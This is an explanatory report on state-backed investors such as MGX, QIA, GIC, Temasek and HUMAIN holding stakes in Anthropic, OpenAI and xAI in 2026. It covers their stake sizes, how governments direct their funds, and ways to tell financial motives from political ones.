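# State-backed shareholders in frontier AI companies: their aims and influence

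## The state-backed shareholders and what they own

State-backed shareholders are investors that a government owns, controls or mainly funds. By November 2026 several of them, mostly from the Persian Gulf and Singapore, had bought into three American companies that train frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and xAI, which makes Grok and has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Google and Meta train such models too, but any fund has been able to buy their shares on stock exchanges for years.

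A government with shares in an AI developer may simply want a financial return. It may also hope for chips, data centres or early use of the models. Some people worry, and others hope, that it will use its position to change how carefully the company tests its models or how fast it releases them. How plausible any of this is depends a good deal on how much of each company these investors own and what kind of shares they hold. Their investments run to billions of dollars, but their stakes, as far as an outsider can work out, are in the low single digits of per cent at most.

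### Kinds of state investor

A sovereign wealth fund invests public money, often a surplus from oil or trade, in financial assets. Examples include the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and Singapore's GIC, which manages the government's foreign reserves. Estimates of QIA's size in September 2025 ranged from $524 billion, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), to $557 billion, in Maceda's report on the news site Zawya.

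Singapore also has Temasek, a state investment company owned by the finance ministry. Temasek owns its assets, whereas GIC manages the government's money. The press tends to ignore this difference, and TechNode Global, for example, calls both sovereign wealth funds.

A development bank, such as France's Bpifrance, lends and invests for a public purpose, such as building up domestic industry. A guidance fund is a Chinese government fund that invests alongside private money in industries the state wants to grow. A treasury is a government's finance ministry, and when it takes shares, the government holds them directly rather than through a fund manager. The US government has also discussed taking shares in AI developers.

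Two of the most active investors fit these categories badly. One is MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment firm founded by Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI conglomerate. Its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). But MGX also closed a $49 billion fund in 2026 with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. According to NDTV, this outside capital separates MGX from the older Gulf funds, which mostly invest government money. The other is HUMAIN, a company under PIF that builds data centres and trains Arabic language models, and also owns part of another AI company.

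### From a funding round to a percentage

A private company raises money in funding rounds, in which it issues new shares at a price agreed with one or more lead investors, and other investors join. The pre-money valuation is what the company is worth at that price before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds the cash. For example, OpenAI's round of early 2026 had a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By the time the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI had commitments of $122 billion, which brought its post-money valuation to $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026).

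The fraction of a company an investor buys is its investment divided by the post-money valuation. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion round at $380 billion post-money, so $1 billion bought about 0.26% of the company. By May, when Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at $965 billion post-money, $1 billion bought about 0.10%. In March, $1 billion bought 0.12% of OpenAI. A stake in xAI was cheaper. xAI (2026) announced a $20 billion round in January without giving a valuation, but Sacra puts it at $230 billion, so $1 billion bought about 0.43%.

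OpenAI went back to investors in the autumn, but the figures for that round are less certain. By 6 November it had closed on a first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with MGX among the buyers, according to unnamed investors and another source cited in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Six days later, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relayed a CNBC report that put the round at $15 billion. OpenAI had originally wanted up to $30 billion.

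Percentage stakes also shrink as each funding round adds new shares. An investor that bought 0.26% of Anthropic in February and did not invest in the May round had about 0.245% afterwards, though the holding's value had risen from $1 billion to roughly $2.4 billion. Investors must keep buying to maintain their percentage, which is one commercial reason the same funds invest in successive rounds.

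A very large funding round can contain little state money. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion round, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to put in $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon's commitment includes $35 billion that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The three commitments left $12 billion for all other investors. MGX co-led the round, but even if it had supplied all of that $12 billion, it would have bought only 1.4% of OpenAI.

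### Voting shares, golden shares and the listings

A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from its portion of the company, because companies can issue classes of shares with the same claim on profits but different voting rights. Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class N shares carry none, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and three other classes exist only for control. Amazon has 1.92 billion Class N shares. At SpaceX, Musk has more than 80% of the voting power, as Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) reported from the company's prospectus, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all vote together.

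A golden share lets its holder veto specified decisions or appoint a director, even though it may be worth almost nothing as an investment. Governments have used golden shares mostly to keep some control over companies they were privatising. Neither Anthropic nor xAI mentioned a golden share when announcing its 2026 funding rounds, and neither disclosed which class of share each state fund received.

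Two of the three American developers now have publicly traded shares. One is xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX bought it in February entirely with its own stock, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share, with a total value of $1.77 trillion according to Avcioglu (2026) in *SpaceX raises $75B in world’s largest initial public offering*. A fund that invested in xAI in January therefore had a small stake in a rocket, satellite and AI conglomerate by the summer.

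Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares were priced at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering, raised another $26 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists seven buyers in that placement, all technology companies. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* values the company at the first close at about $1.3 trillion on existing shares, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted. The diluted figure includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options.

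OpenAI filed confidential listing papers in June but has put off its own debut, probably to 2027.

### Who holds what

Developers do not list every investor when they announce a round, so investors' own announcements are also worth checking. Anthropic left QIA out of its May list, but QIA (2026) announced the same day that it had joined the round, its third in a row. xAI left HUMAIN out of its January list, and HUMAIN later disclosed that it had invested $3 billion. The MGX and GIC entries for Anthropic's 2026 rounds come from Anthropic's lists, and GIC (2026) separately confirmed that it led the February round after investing in the previous one.

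The entries for OpenAI have the weakest sourcing. Converge Digest cites OpenAI for MGX's role in the March round, and the trade site People Matters is the source for Temasek's. The information on MGX's purchases in Anthropic's public offering comes from a Bloomberg report, which *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) summarised for Gulf News.

The French developer Mistral named Bpifrance among its existing investors when it announced its September 2025 funding round, and Bpifrance had also joined earlier rounds. Bpifrance is also a partner of Mistral and MGX in Campus AI, a venture that plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France.

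**Announced or reported holdings, as of 23 November 2026**

| Investor | Government behind it | Developer | Known purchases | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | Anthropic | Co-led February 2026 round; joined May 2026 round; bought more in the listing | Undisclosed; paper gain of about $20 billion |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | OpenAI | Co-led March 2026 round; joined November 2026 round (unnamed sources) | Undisclosed |
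| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | xAI, now SpaceX | January 2026 round | Undisclosed |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 rounds | Undisclosed |
| QIA | Qatar | xAI, now SpaceX | January 2026 round | Undisclosed |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | September 2025 round; led February 2026 round with the US firm Coatue; co-led May 2026 round | Undisclosed; reported investment above $4.5 billion |
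| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | February and May 2026 rounds | Undisclosed |
| Temasek | Singapore | OpenAI | March 2026 round (press report) | Undisclosed |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia (through PIF) | xAI, now SpaceX | January 2026 round | $3 billion invested; estimated 0.24% of the merged company |
| Bpifrance | France | Mistral | Early rounds; named as an existing investor in September 2025 | Undisclosed |

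These are announced purchases. Investors have less reason to announce sales, so a fund could have sold part of its holding since.

The table leaves out Chinese state funds because none has a confirmed shareholding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October, but Nairametrics does not name the investors.

Many stakes are listed as "undisclosed" because the disclosure rules let small shareholders stay anonymous. Anthropic's prospectus did not have to name holders below 5% unless they were selling shares, and every state fund is below 5%. The only shareholders large enough that it had to name them were Amazon, with about 14.7% after the listing, and Alphabet, Google's parent, with about 13.7%.

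An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's close. A holding cannot have gained more than it is worth, so MGX's shares were worth at least that much, which is about 1.5% of Anthropic's existing shares or 1.1% of the fully diluted count. The prospectus did not identify MGX, so it presumably held less than 5% before the offering. Its actual stake is between these limits, likely nearer the lower one.

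The range of possible stakes is wider for GIC. Bloomberg has reported that it invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic in total. If GIC had spent $4.5 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion, it would have bought about 2.5% of the company, while the same sum in May 2026 would have bought under 0.5%. GIC invested in both of those rounds and the one between, so its stake lies between those figures, minus some dilution.

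Among the state-backed investors in the three American developers, only HUMAIN has published how much it invested. Its $3 billion bought about 1.3% of xAI in January, and the stake became a much smaller share of the combined company when xAI merged with SpaceX a few weeks later. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg estimate of 0.24%, which equals $3 billion divided by the merged company's $1.25 trillion valuation. HUMAIN nonetheless calls itself a significant minority shareholder. A 0.24% stake would be worth a little over $4 billion at SpaceX's listing price.

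For comparison, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public in 2012, and one of Accel's partners sat on the board, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. The article also reports that at least 95 investors have money in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so MGX's habit of backing direct competitors is no longer unusual and, taken alone, is weak evidence of what Abu Dhabi wants.

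### Why developers took the money

According to Semafor, Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf investment on national security and moral grounds but then backtracked. QIA's purchase in September 2025 marked the change.

The most obvious reason AI companies turn to state-backed investors is the cost of compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run their models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter alone was $10.9 billion. Venture capital firms were not set up to provide such large sums. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before going public, while Anthropic raised more than $130 billion before listing. When Menlo Ventures, an established Silicon Valley firm, wanted to invest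 more in Anthropic in 2024, it had to raise $750 million from many small investors. MGX, by contrast, plans to spend around $10 billion a year.

Some of these investors can also provide more than money. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* cites a CNBC report that OpenAI might pair the Emirati investment with a deal for computing capacity from the UAE.

The developers may not have needed state funds. Three companies supplied about 90% of OpenAI's March round. The November round is stronger evidence that OpenAI depended on state investors, because it had cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors became less enthusiastic about AI, and a group from the UAE was among those still willing to buy. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its listing and private placement, so it now has less reason than OpenAI to accept a state investor's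 terms.

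## How governments direct their investment funds

A state investor can bargain with an AI company on its government's behalf only if the government can tell it what to bargain for. The government might do this when it writes the fund's mandate, appoints the board, decides whether to approve a large purchase, or reviews the accounts, or when the fund votes its shares. Norway publishes most of the details of how it directs its fund. Singapore publishes a fair amount and the Gulf states much less, although in the Gulf it is usually easy to identify who is in charge.

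### The mandate

A fund's mandate sets out what the money is for, what the fund may buy and how much risk it may take. In Norway, the finance ministry writes the mandate and Norges Bank, the central bank, carries it out. The objective, according to the Norwegian Government's *GAPP Principle 19*, is the highest long-term return after costs, within set risk limits. The ministry can add political conditions, but it has to write them into a public document. For instance, it can bar the fund from buying a government's bonds when Norway supports large-scale UN sanctions against that country.

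The ministry also drew up ethical guidelines for excluding companies. An independent Council on Ethics recommends exclusions, the executive board of Norges Bank decides on them, and the public can read both the recommendations and the decisions. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the exclusions in an open vote, pending a review, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies.

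Other governments can see a sale as political even when the fund is open about its decisions. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) describes how Norway's fund sold $400 million of Walmart shares over reports of child labour. The American ambassador accused Norway of passing a national judgement on the company's ethics.

Saudi Arabia's PIF openly pursues both financial returns and domestic economic development. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 is to build competitive industries at home, get more out of its strategic assets and maximise long-term returns, according to Arab News' *Saudi PIF retains top sovereign wealth fund ranking for 3rd year* (2026). Global SWF, a research and consulting firm, put PIF's domestic allocation at 79% and QIA's at 25% in its annual rating of state investors, the *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025). Buying AI shares in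 the hope of attracting data centres to Saudi Arabia would fit PIF's mandate.

Singapore's GIC may invest only abroad, so the government can't use it to prop up local companies. Temasek may invest anywhere.

Abu Dhabi's government made its important choice about AI investment when it created MGX, a fund set up to invest in AI, so it does not need to tell the fund to do so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, when the emirate decided that it needed a dedicated AI fund. Roll (2026), a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, counts three other Abu Dhabi funds, ADIA, Mubadala and ADQ, among the world's largest and most active. A ruler with several funds can assign an investment to whichever one has a suitable mandate, without changing the mandates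 of the others.

### The board

A government that controls appointments to a fund's board rarely needs to give orders, because directors who share its priorities will usually act on them unprompted. In the Gulf, some directors set those priorities themselves.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, which co-founded MGX. He therefore has an interest in the return on MGX's Anthropic shares, in what G42 could do with better technology, and in the UAE's relations with Washington. One of these interests could influence how he handles another without any message between offices for an outsider to find.

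Saudi Arabia's crown prince and prime minister, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs both the Public Investment Fund and its AI company, HUMAIN. In Qatar, the emir appoints the board of the Qatar Investment Authority.

Singapore's government chooses the directors of GIC and Temasek, but the country's separately elected president must approve each appointment. This check is meant to protect the national reserves from government overspending, which is a somewhat different aim from keeping politics out of investments. Serving ministers sit on GIC's board, and Temasek's chairman, Teo Chee Hean, is a former deputy prime minister. Both investors say the government leaves individual investments to their managers, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot verify it.

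Norway's government appoints the executive board of Norges Bank, but the bank's mandate requires it to invest and vote independently of the ministry.

### Purchases, votes and accounts

A fund's board or one of its committees usually decides on large purchases. If the chairman is a minister or a ruler's brother, the board's normal approval process can therefore also give a multibillion-dollar purchase political consent, even if he considers only the price. Semafor's report on MGX's purchase in Anthropic's May 2026 round included a photograph of Sheikh Tahnoon chairing an MGX board meeting on 25 May, but Semafor did not report whether the directors discussed Anthropic.

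This step matters less for Norway, whose fund mostly buys listed shares and bonds abroad. The fund has traditionally not invested in private equity, which is why it did not take part in the funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Norges Bank also votes independently of the ministry. According to the Norwegian Government, the bank uses its ownership rights to safeguard the fund's long-term financial interests, and it publishes its principles and its expectations of companies. It also publishes its votes, including those on AI proposals. A Gulf or Singaporean fund with shares in an unlisted developer votes in private, if it can vote at all. If it can't, its government would have to ask the company directly for anything it wanted.

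Published accounts let outsiders notice when a fund makes a purchase that makes little financial sense, while the government that owns the fund can see its books either way. In 2025 Global SWF covered 31 sovereign investors in the Middle East and North Africa, of which 14 did not disclose their total assets and 25 did not report returns. QIA was among the 14, so figures for its size are estimates. Global SWF also noted that QIA had stopped publishing its organisation chart. Bloomberg's *Biggest Gulf Wealth Funds Are Faulted for Lagging on Governance* reported that Global SWF had made the same complaint four years earlier. Mubadala, one of MGX's two founders, stopped publishing one-year returns in 2024.

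In Singapore and Norway, spending rules also give politicians their own reason to care about the funds' returns. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-term real return on the assets of GIC and Temasek, and Norway's can spend about 3% of its fund each year. A poor investment therefore leaves less money for future budgets.

### What MGX's outside investors change

NDTV reports that MGX set itself up to work like a global asset manager, raising money from institutions, as it did for its $49 billion fund, and investing alongside its sponsors.

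In funds of this kind, outside investors usually provide money, and the manager picks the investments and has a duty to run the fund for the investors' benefit. If MGX were to overpay for OpenAI shares because Abu Dhabi wanted goodwill in Washington, a foreign pension fund that had invested with MGX would bear part of the cost. The pension fund could complain or sue, but it would more likely decline to invest in MGX's next fund. That would make it harder for MGX to reach its goal of managing more than $100 billion.

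I doubt that this restrains Abu Dhabi very much, for a few reasons.

 

Outside investors in such funds normally have no say over individual purchases, and these investors knew who chaired MGX when they joined. If MGX pursues a political aim by buying at the same price as everyone else in a round, and the UAE gets a friendlier hearing as a result, the outside investors have lost nothing and have no grounds for complaint. The developers' announcements also don't show whether the shares went to the new fund or to MGX's sponsors. The outside money could even increase Abu Dhabi's influence, since the national security adviser now chairs a firm that invests other people's billions as well as the emirate's own.

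### The Santiago Principles and the OECD guidelines

Western governments were uneasy about state investors before AI was involved. Kuwait's purchase of 20% of British Petroleum caused a row in 1987, and ADIA put $7.5 billion into Citigroup in November 2007. In 2008, a group of 26 funds responded to such worries with the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of 24 principles. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), a membership body, maintains the code. According to its *Santiago Principles*, one of the code's purposes is to help people understand the funds as professional, independent and financially oriented investors.

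Under Principle 19, a fund's investment decisions "should aim to maximise risk-adjusted financial returns" on economic and financial grounds. Sub-principle 19.1 allows other considerations if the fund sets them out clearly in its investment policy and discloses them publicly. The code therefore allows a state to buy AI shares for strategic reasons, as long as it discloses them. PIF's published strategy partly meets this standard, but its general aim of building domestic industry does little to explain why HUMAIN bought shares in xAI. GIC reproduces the principle in its *Investment and Risk Management Framework*, which sets out how it follows the code.

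Under Principle 20, a fund should not use privileged information or improper influence from its government to compete with private investors. An intelligence service's view of an AI company would presumably count as privileged information. Under Principle 21, a fund that uses its shareholder rights should do so in line with its investment policy and to protect the financial value of its investment. It should also disclose its general approach to voting in listed companies. This disclosure rule does not apply to a stake in OpenAI, which is not listed.

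A fund that ignores the principles faces no formal penalty. They are subordinate to local law, and the IFSWF asks members to assess themselves every three years. Global SWF points out that nobody audits or scores these assessments. Bernstein and colleagues thought in 2013 that compliance on transparency was quite limited.

Forum membership is a poor guide to a fund's conduct. Norway's fund left the forum in 2016, but the government has published detailed answers on how it follows the principles. The state funds of Iran and Russia had both completed their self-assessments before they ceased to be full members in 2021. Global SWF attributes their loss of full membership to sanctions, which it says probably stopped them from paying the £32,000 annual fee. QIA is a member in good standing, and IFSWF featured its new joint venture with the Spanish state investor Cofides in a newsletter (2026).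 The founding members managed about 75% of the world's sovereign wealth in 2008, while the 43 members in 2025 managed about 50%.

In *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, Das, who advises the IFSWF, defends the code against recent critics. He argues that they mistake a broad system of financial governance for a set of transparency guidelines. He is right that the code is broad. According to Türkiye Wealth Fund's *Efforts to Regulate Sovereign Wealth Funds (SWF)*, only the last seven principles concern investment and risk, and the rest cover a fund's legal basis, objectives and management. But someone who wants to know why a state bought into an AI company has to rely on subprinciple 19.1, which only works if the fund is candid.

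The code also fits the newer AI investors poorly. It was written for government-owned funds, but MGX has an AI conglomerate as a co-founder and manages outsiders' money, and HUMAIN is an operating company. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, has separate guidelines for state-controlled companies, last revised in 2024. Under these, a government should explain publicly why it owns a company, set broad objectives, and let the board work without interfering in daily management. It should also keep its role as owner separate from its role as regulator.

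The OECD guidelines are meant for state-controlled companies like HUMAIN. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs HUMAIN, its parent fund and the cabinet, which is hard to reconcile with the separation they recommend. But the guidelines are not binding, and Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and Singapore are not OECD members. The guidelines also would not cover Anthropic or OpenAI, because a stake of about 1% does not give a state control.

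### Governance scores

Nobody scores the Santiago self-assessments, so journalists and the funds themselves often use Global SWF's scoreboard. The firm uses only public information to answer 25 equally weighted yes-or-no questions about each of 200 sovereign wealth and public pension funds: ten on governance, ten on sustainability and five on resilience. The average score in Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026) was 60%, and Temasek and Norway's fund were among nine institutions with a perfect score. The averages for the Middle East, Africa and Latin America were each below 50%, according to a Global SWF press release (2026).

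The fund-by-fund results for 2025 look strange next to the chain of command.

| Investor | Who is at the top | Aim or scope | Global SWF score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | The UAE's national security adviser is chairman | AI investment | Not listed |
| PIF, parent of HUMAIN | The Saudi crown prince is chairman | Domestic industry, strategic assets and returns | 100% |
| QIA | The emir of Qatar appoints the board | Invests at home and abroad | 68% |
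| Temasek | The government picks directors, with the president's consent | Long-term returns, at home and abroad | 100% |
| GIC | The government picks directors, with the president's consent | Long-term returns, abroad only | 64% |
| Norway's fund | The finance ministry sets the mandate; Norges Bank invests | Highest long-term return within risk limits | 92% |

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) scored higher than Norway's fund because the scores mostly measure what a fund publishes. A fund gets the point for its governance structure by explaining clearly who is in charge, regardless of who that is. PIF rose from 28% in 2020 to 100% in 2025 by disclosing more and adding sustainability reports, while the crown prince remained chairman. Countries whose funds scored above 66% on average included Libya and Türkiye but not the United States or Japan.

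One of Global SWF's questions gives a point to funds that pursue economic or social advancement as well as returns. Anyone worried about political direction would score this the other way, because such an aim could pull a fund away from returns. In 2026 the firm also changed a question to take account of whether a fund uses AI or invests in it, so buying Anthropic shares could help a fund look better governed.

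Global SWF sends each fund its preliminary score and gives it five weeks to respond. In 2025, nine of the 14 largest sovereign wealth funds argued their case and got higher scores. GIC declined to do so, which may account for some of the gap between it and Temasek. Global SWF does not charge funds for the rating, but discloses that 45 of the 200 funds have subscribed to its data service or sent people to its courses. It also warns that a high score does not make a fund more trustworthy.

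Funds still advertise their results. PIF lost its perfect score in 2026 but tied for first among Middle Eastern sovereign funds. USSA International (2026) promoted this ranking in a social media post that it filed with the US Justice Department under the law on foreign agents.

### When politicians help run a fund

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether sovereign wealth funds invest differently when politicians help manage them. They collected 2,662 deals that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007, and noted whether politicians helped manage each fund and whether it relied mainly on outside managers. For each deal, they recorded whether the fund invested at home, how expensive the sector was at the time, and how prices changed over the next year. Because many of the companies were unlisted, they measured prices using the price-to-earnings ratio (share price divided by annual profit per share)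 of listed companies in the same industry and country.

Funds with politicians in their management made 45% of their deals at home, compared with 31% for other funds. Funds with outside managers made only 8% at home. With deals weighted by size and outside managers accounted for, political involvement was associated with a 41-percentage-point higher chance of investing at home. These funds also bought into sectors whose price-to-earnings ratios were higher by about four. Those ratios fell by 4.2% over the following year, while ratios in sectors chosen by externally managed funds rose by 2.3%.

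The authors think that these funds chased trends and supported weak local industries when they invested at home. Another explanation is that politicians know of good local companies that the market has overlooked, but the later fall in prices counts against it. Among companies that already had listed shares, investments by politically influenced funds returned 16% less over six months. The pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant when measured by company profits, for which the authors had much less data.

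Funds with strategic goals, such as domestic development, were more likely to invest at home only if politicians also helped run them. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) now meets both conditions, and most of its money is invested in the country.

The study acknowledges that it cannot separate cause from association. A government that puts politicians in charge of its fund may differ from other governments in many ways, any of which could explain the investments. The study's governance data date only from 2008, but it applies them to deals going back to 1984. Its percentages imply that only seven funds in the sample had politicians in charge: four in Asia, two in the Middle East and one in the West. Norway's fund was not in the sample.

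The AI stakes differ from the investments in the study, where the average purchase was $158 million and bought 57% of a company. The Gulf and Singaporean funds have paid billions for a percent or so of companies in another country. A preference for investing at home would, if anything, have kept that money out of California, unless the funds expected the shares to bring business to their own countries. The finding about expensive sectors is more relevant, since AI companies were expensive in 2026, though MGX's paper gain on Anthropic points the other way so far. The study measured where funds put their money and how prices moved afterwards, but not whether the funds changed anything the companies did.

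## How to tell a financial aim from a political one

A government may have several aims in buying shares in an AI company, and it rarely has a reason to say which was decisive. The most obvious is a financial return. An oil exporter may also want to diversify, so that its wealth doesn't fall whenever the oil price does. Other benefits go to the country and don't appear in the accounts of the fund that holds the shares. A government may hope the shares will help it build an AI industry at home or obtain chips and models it couldn't otherwise easily buy. It may also want diplomatic standing, which in AI often means goodwill from the US government, since most of the leading companies are American.

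Return and diversification are financial aims, and the rest are political in the loose sense that the country, rather than the fund, benefits. Officials blur the line by using "diversification" for two things. One is an oil exporter buying foreign shares, as a private investor in its position would. The other is using public money to build a new industry at home, which a private investor would do only if it were profitable. According to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*, MGX has been central to Abu Dhabi's efforts to put its oil wealth into technologies that could reshape the world economy, which could describe either kind of diversification.

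### The trade-off as a formula

Suppose a fund ranks its possible investments by a simple sum:

value to the fund = expected return + *w* × national benefit

Both the return and the benefit are in dollars a year. The weight *w* is how much the fund values a dollar of national benefit compared with a dollar of profit. It is zero for a purely financial fund and one for a fund that values the two equally.

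Suppose a fund has $1 billion to invest. An ordinary investment should return 10% a year, or $100 million. Shares in an AI company should return only 8%, or $80 million, but the company might build a data centre in the fund's country. If the fund picks the AI shares, it gives up $20 million a year in expected returns for the chance of a data centre. If the government thinks the data centre would be worth $50 million a year to the country, the choice makes sense only when *w* is at least 0.4. The cost also compounds, so after ten years of reinvesting its returns, the fund would have about $2.16 billion instead of $2.59 billion.

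Any comparison of expected returns has to account for risk. An oil exporter with no political aim might accept 9.5% instead of 10% on an investment that does well when oil does badly, because the investment would offset some of its losses on oil.

An outsider who could see the $20 million sacrifice would have good evidence of a political aim. But if the AI shares are also expected to return 10%, a fund sacrifices nothing by buying them. A fund that cares about the data centre will prefer them, and a purely financial fund may well buy them too, so an outsider can't tell the two purchases apart. AI shares in 2026 were probably close to this case, since plenty of private investors wanted them for the return alone.

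### Five tests

An outsider can't observe *w* or the return a fund expected, but can look at how the fund behaves.

1. Does the fund pay the same price as private co-investors? Private firms have no use for a benefit to Singapore or Abu Dhabi, so a price they also pay probably makes financial sense. This test misses a fund that pays the going price but buys far more than it otherwise would. It is also weak when most private investors have dropped out because they think the price is too high.
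2. Does it hold rivals? An investor that wants a return may back several competitors because it doesn't know which will win. A state trying to build a national champion would concentrate on one. But a state that wants access to the best models, whoever makes them, would also buy shares in all the rivals.
3. Does it buy where it has no national project? Politics is a likelier explanation if a fund buys only in industries and countries where its government wants something besides profit.
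4. Does it sell on price? A financial investor sells when the shares cost more than it thinks they are worth. A state that values its relationship with the company has a reason to keep them, though patient financial investors also hold shares through expensive periods.
5. Does a side agreement come with the shares? A commercial or diplomatic deal made alongside a purchase can be the national benefit in writing.

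An older example of a possible side agreement involves Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that later co-founded MGX. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric and wanted to become one of the company's ten largest shareholders. In 2010 the two set up a finance venture with equal contributions, partly to develop Abu Dhabi's financial sector and train its citizens. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, argue that the venture was a favour in return for Mubadala's capital. They cite the ratings agency Moody's, which judged the venture's profitability to be modest. The order of events does not prove a bargain, and General Electric may have wanted a business in Abu Dhabi anyway. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that the AI stakes are too small to matter to a government.

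### GIC and Temasek

Singapore's two investors explain their AI stakes mostly in financial terms. Temasek's chief executive, Dilhan Pillay, called AI a "structural, long-term driver of value creation", according to The Straits Times' *Temasek to grow AI investments to 15% of its portfolio by 2031*. Temasek plans to raise its AI investments from about 6% of its portfolio to as much as 15%. At the portfolio's present size of S$518 billion, that would take them from about S$31 billion to as much as S$78 billion.

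GIC's chief executive, Lim Chow Kiat, gave a similar reason for investing more in the United States. He said in Bloomberg's *GIC Lifts Americas Investments on AI Boom; APAC Holdings Fall* that AI benefits that country most because so many American companies can use it. The Americas' share of GIC's assets rose from 44% to 49% in the year to March 2025. Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, said that Anthropic kept standing out in conversations with customers. He also said, in Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*, that the company's technical ability, mission and emphasis on responsible development had strengthened GIC's confidence.

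A fund's actions are better evidence of its aims than its statements, since any fund would describe its purchases in a flattering way. GIC led Anthropic's February 2026 round with Coatue, a private American firm. *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026) lists D.E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and ICONIQ among the other prominent investors. Temasek also joined the round. Anthropic announced a single valuation for it, so there is no sign that Singapore's funds paid more than the private investors.

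Temasek invests widely. It holds shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, in chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC, and in American and Chinese cloud businesses. It bought Neoen, a French renewable energy company, with the Canadian manager Brookfield. It's hard to think of a Singaporean national project that would explain the whole list. GIC has announced a stake in only one of the three American developers, so the test about rivals is less useful for judging its aims.

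The timing of the Anthropic purchases also counts against a diplomatic motive. Weeks after the February round, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it usually applies to firms associated with foreign adversaries, according to The Business Times' *Will GIC and Temasek’s investments in blacklisted AI firm Anthropic backfire?*. GIC and Temasek both bought again in May, though the label would have given investors who mainly wanted goodwill in Washington an easy reason to stay out.

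It is harder to tell whether either of them sells holdings because they have become expensive. Temasek sold S$31 billion of assets in its last financial year and invested S$51 billion, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨淡馬錫:計劃大增人工智能投資比例至15%*. But Reuters' *Temasek targets big jump in AI investments* (2026) reports that Temasek declined to disclose its stakes in AI companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold any of them for that reason. Its target for 2031 also gives it a reason to keep buying at high prices. Chia Song Hwee, who runs Temasek's global investment arm, expects periods of overvaluation but thinks investors can't let them keep them away.

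GIC intends to hold its Anthropic shares "through the IPO and beyond". It had invested more than $4.5 billion, and its stake of roughly 1% was worth about $15 billion at the listing price. The plan to hold fits either aim, because a state that valued its relationship with the company would keep the shares, and so would a pension fund with a long horizon.

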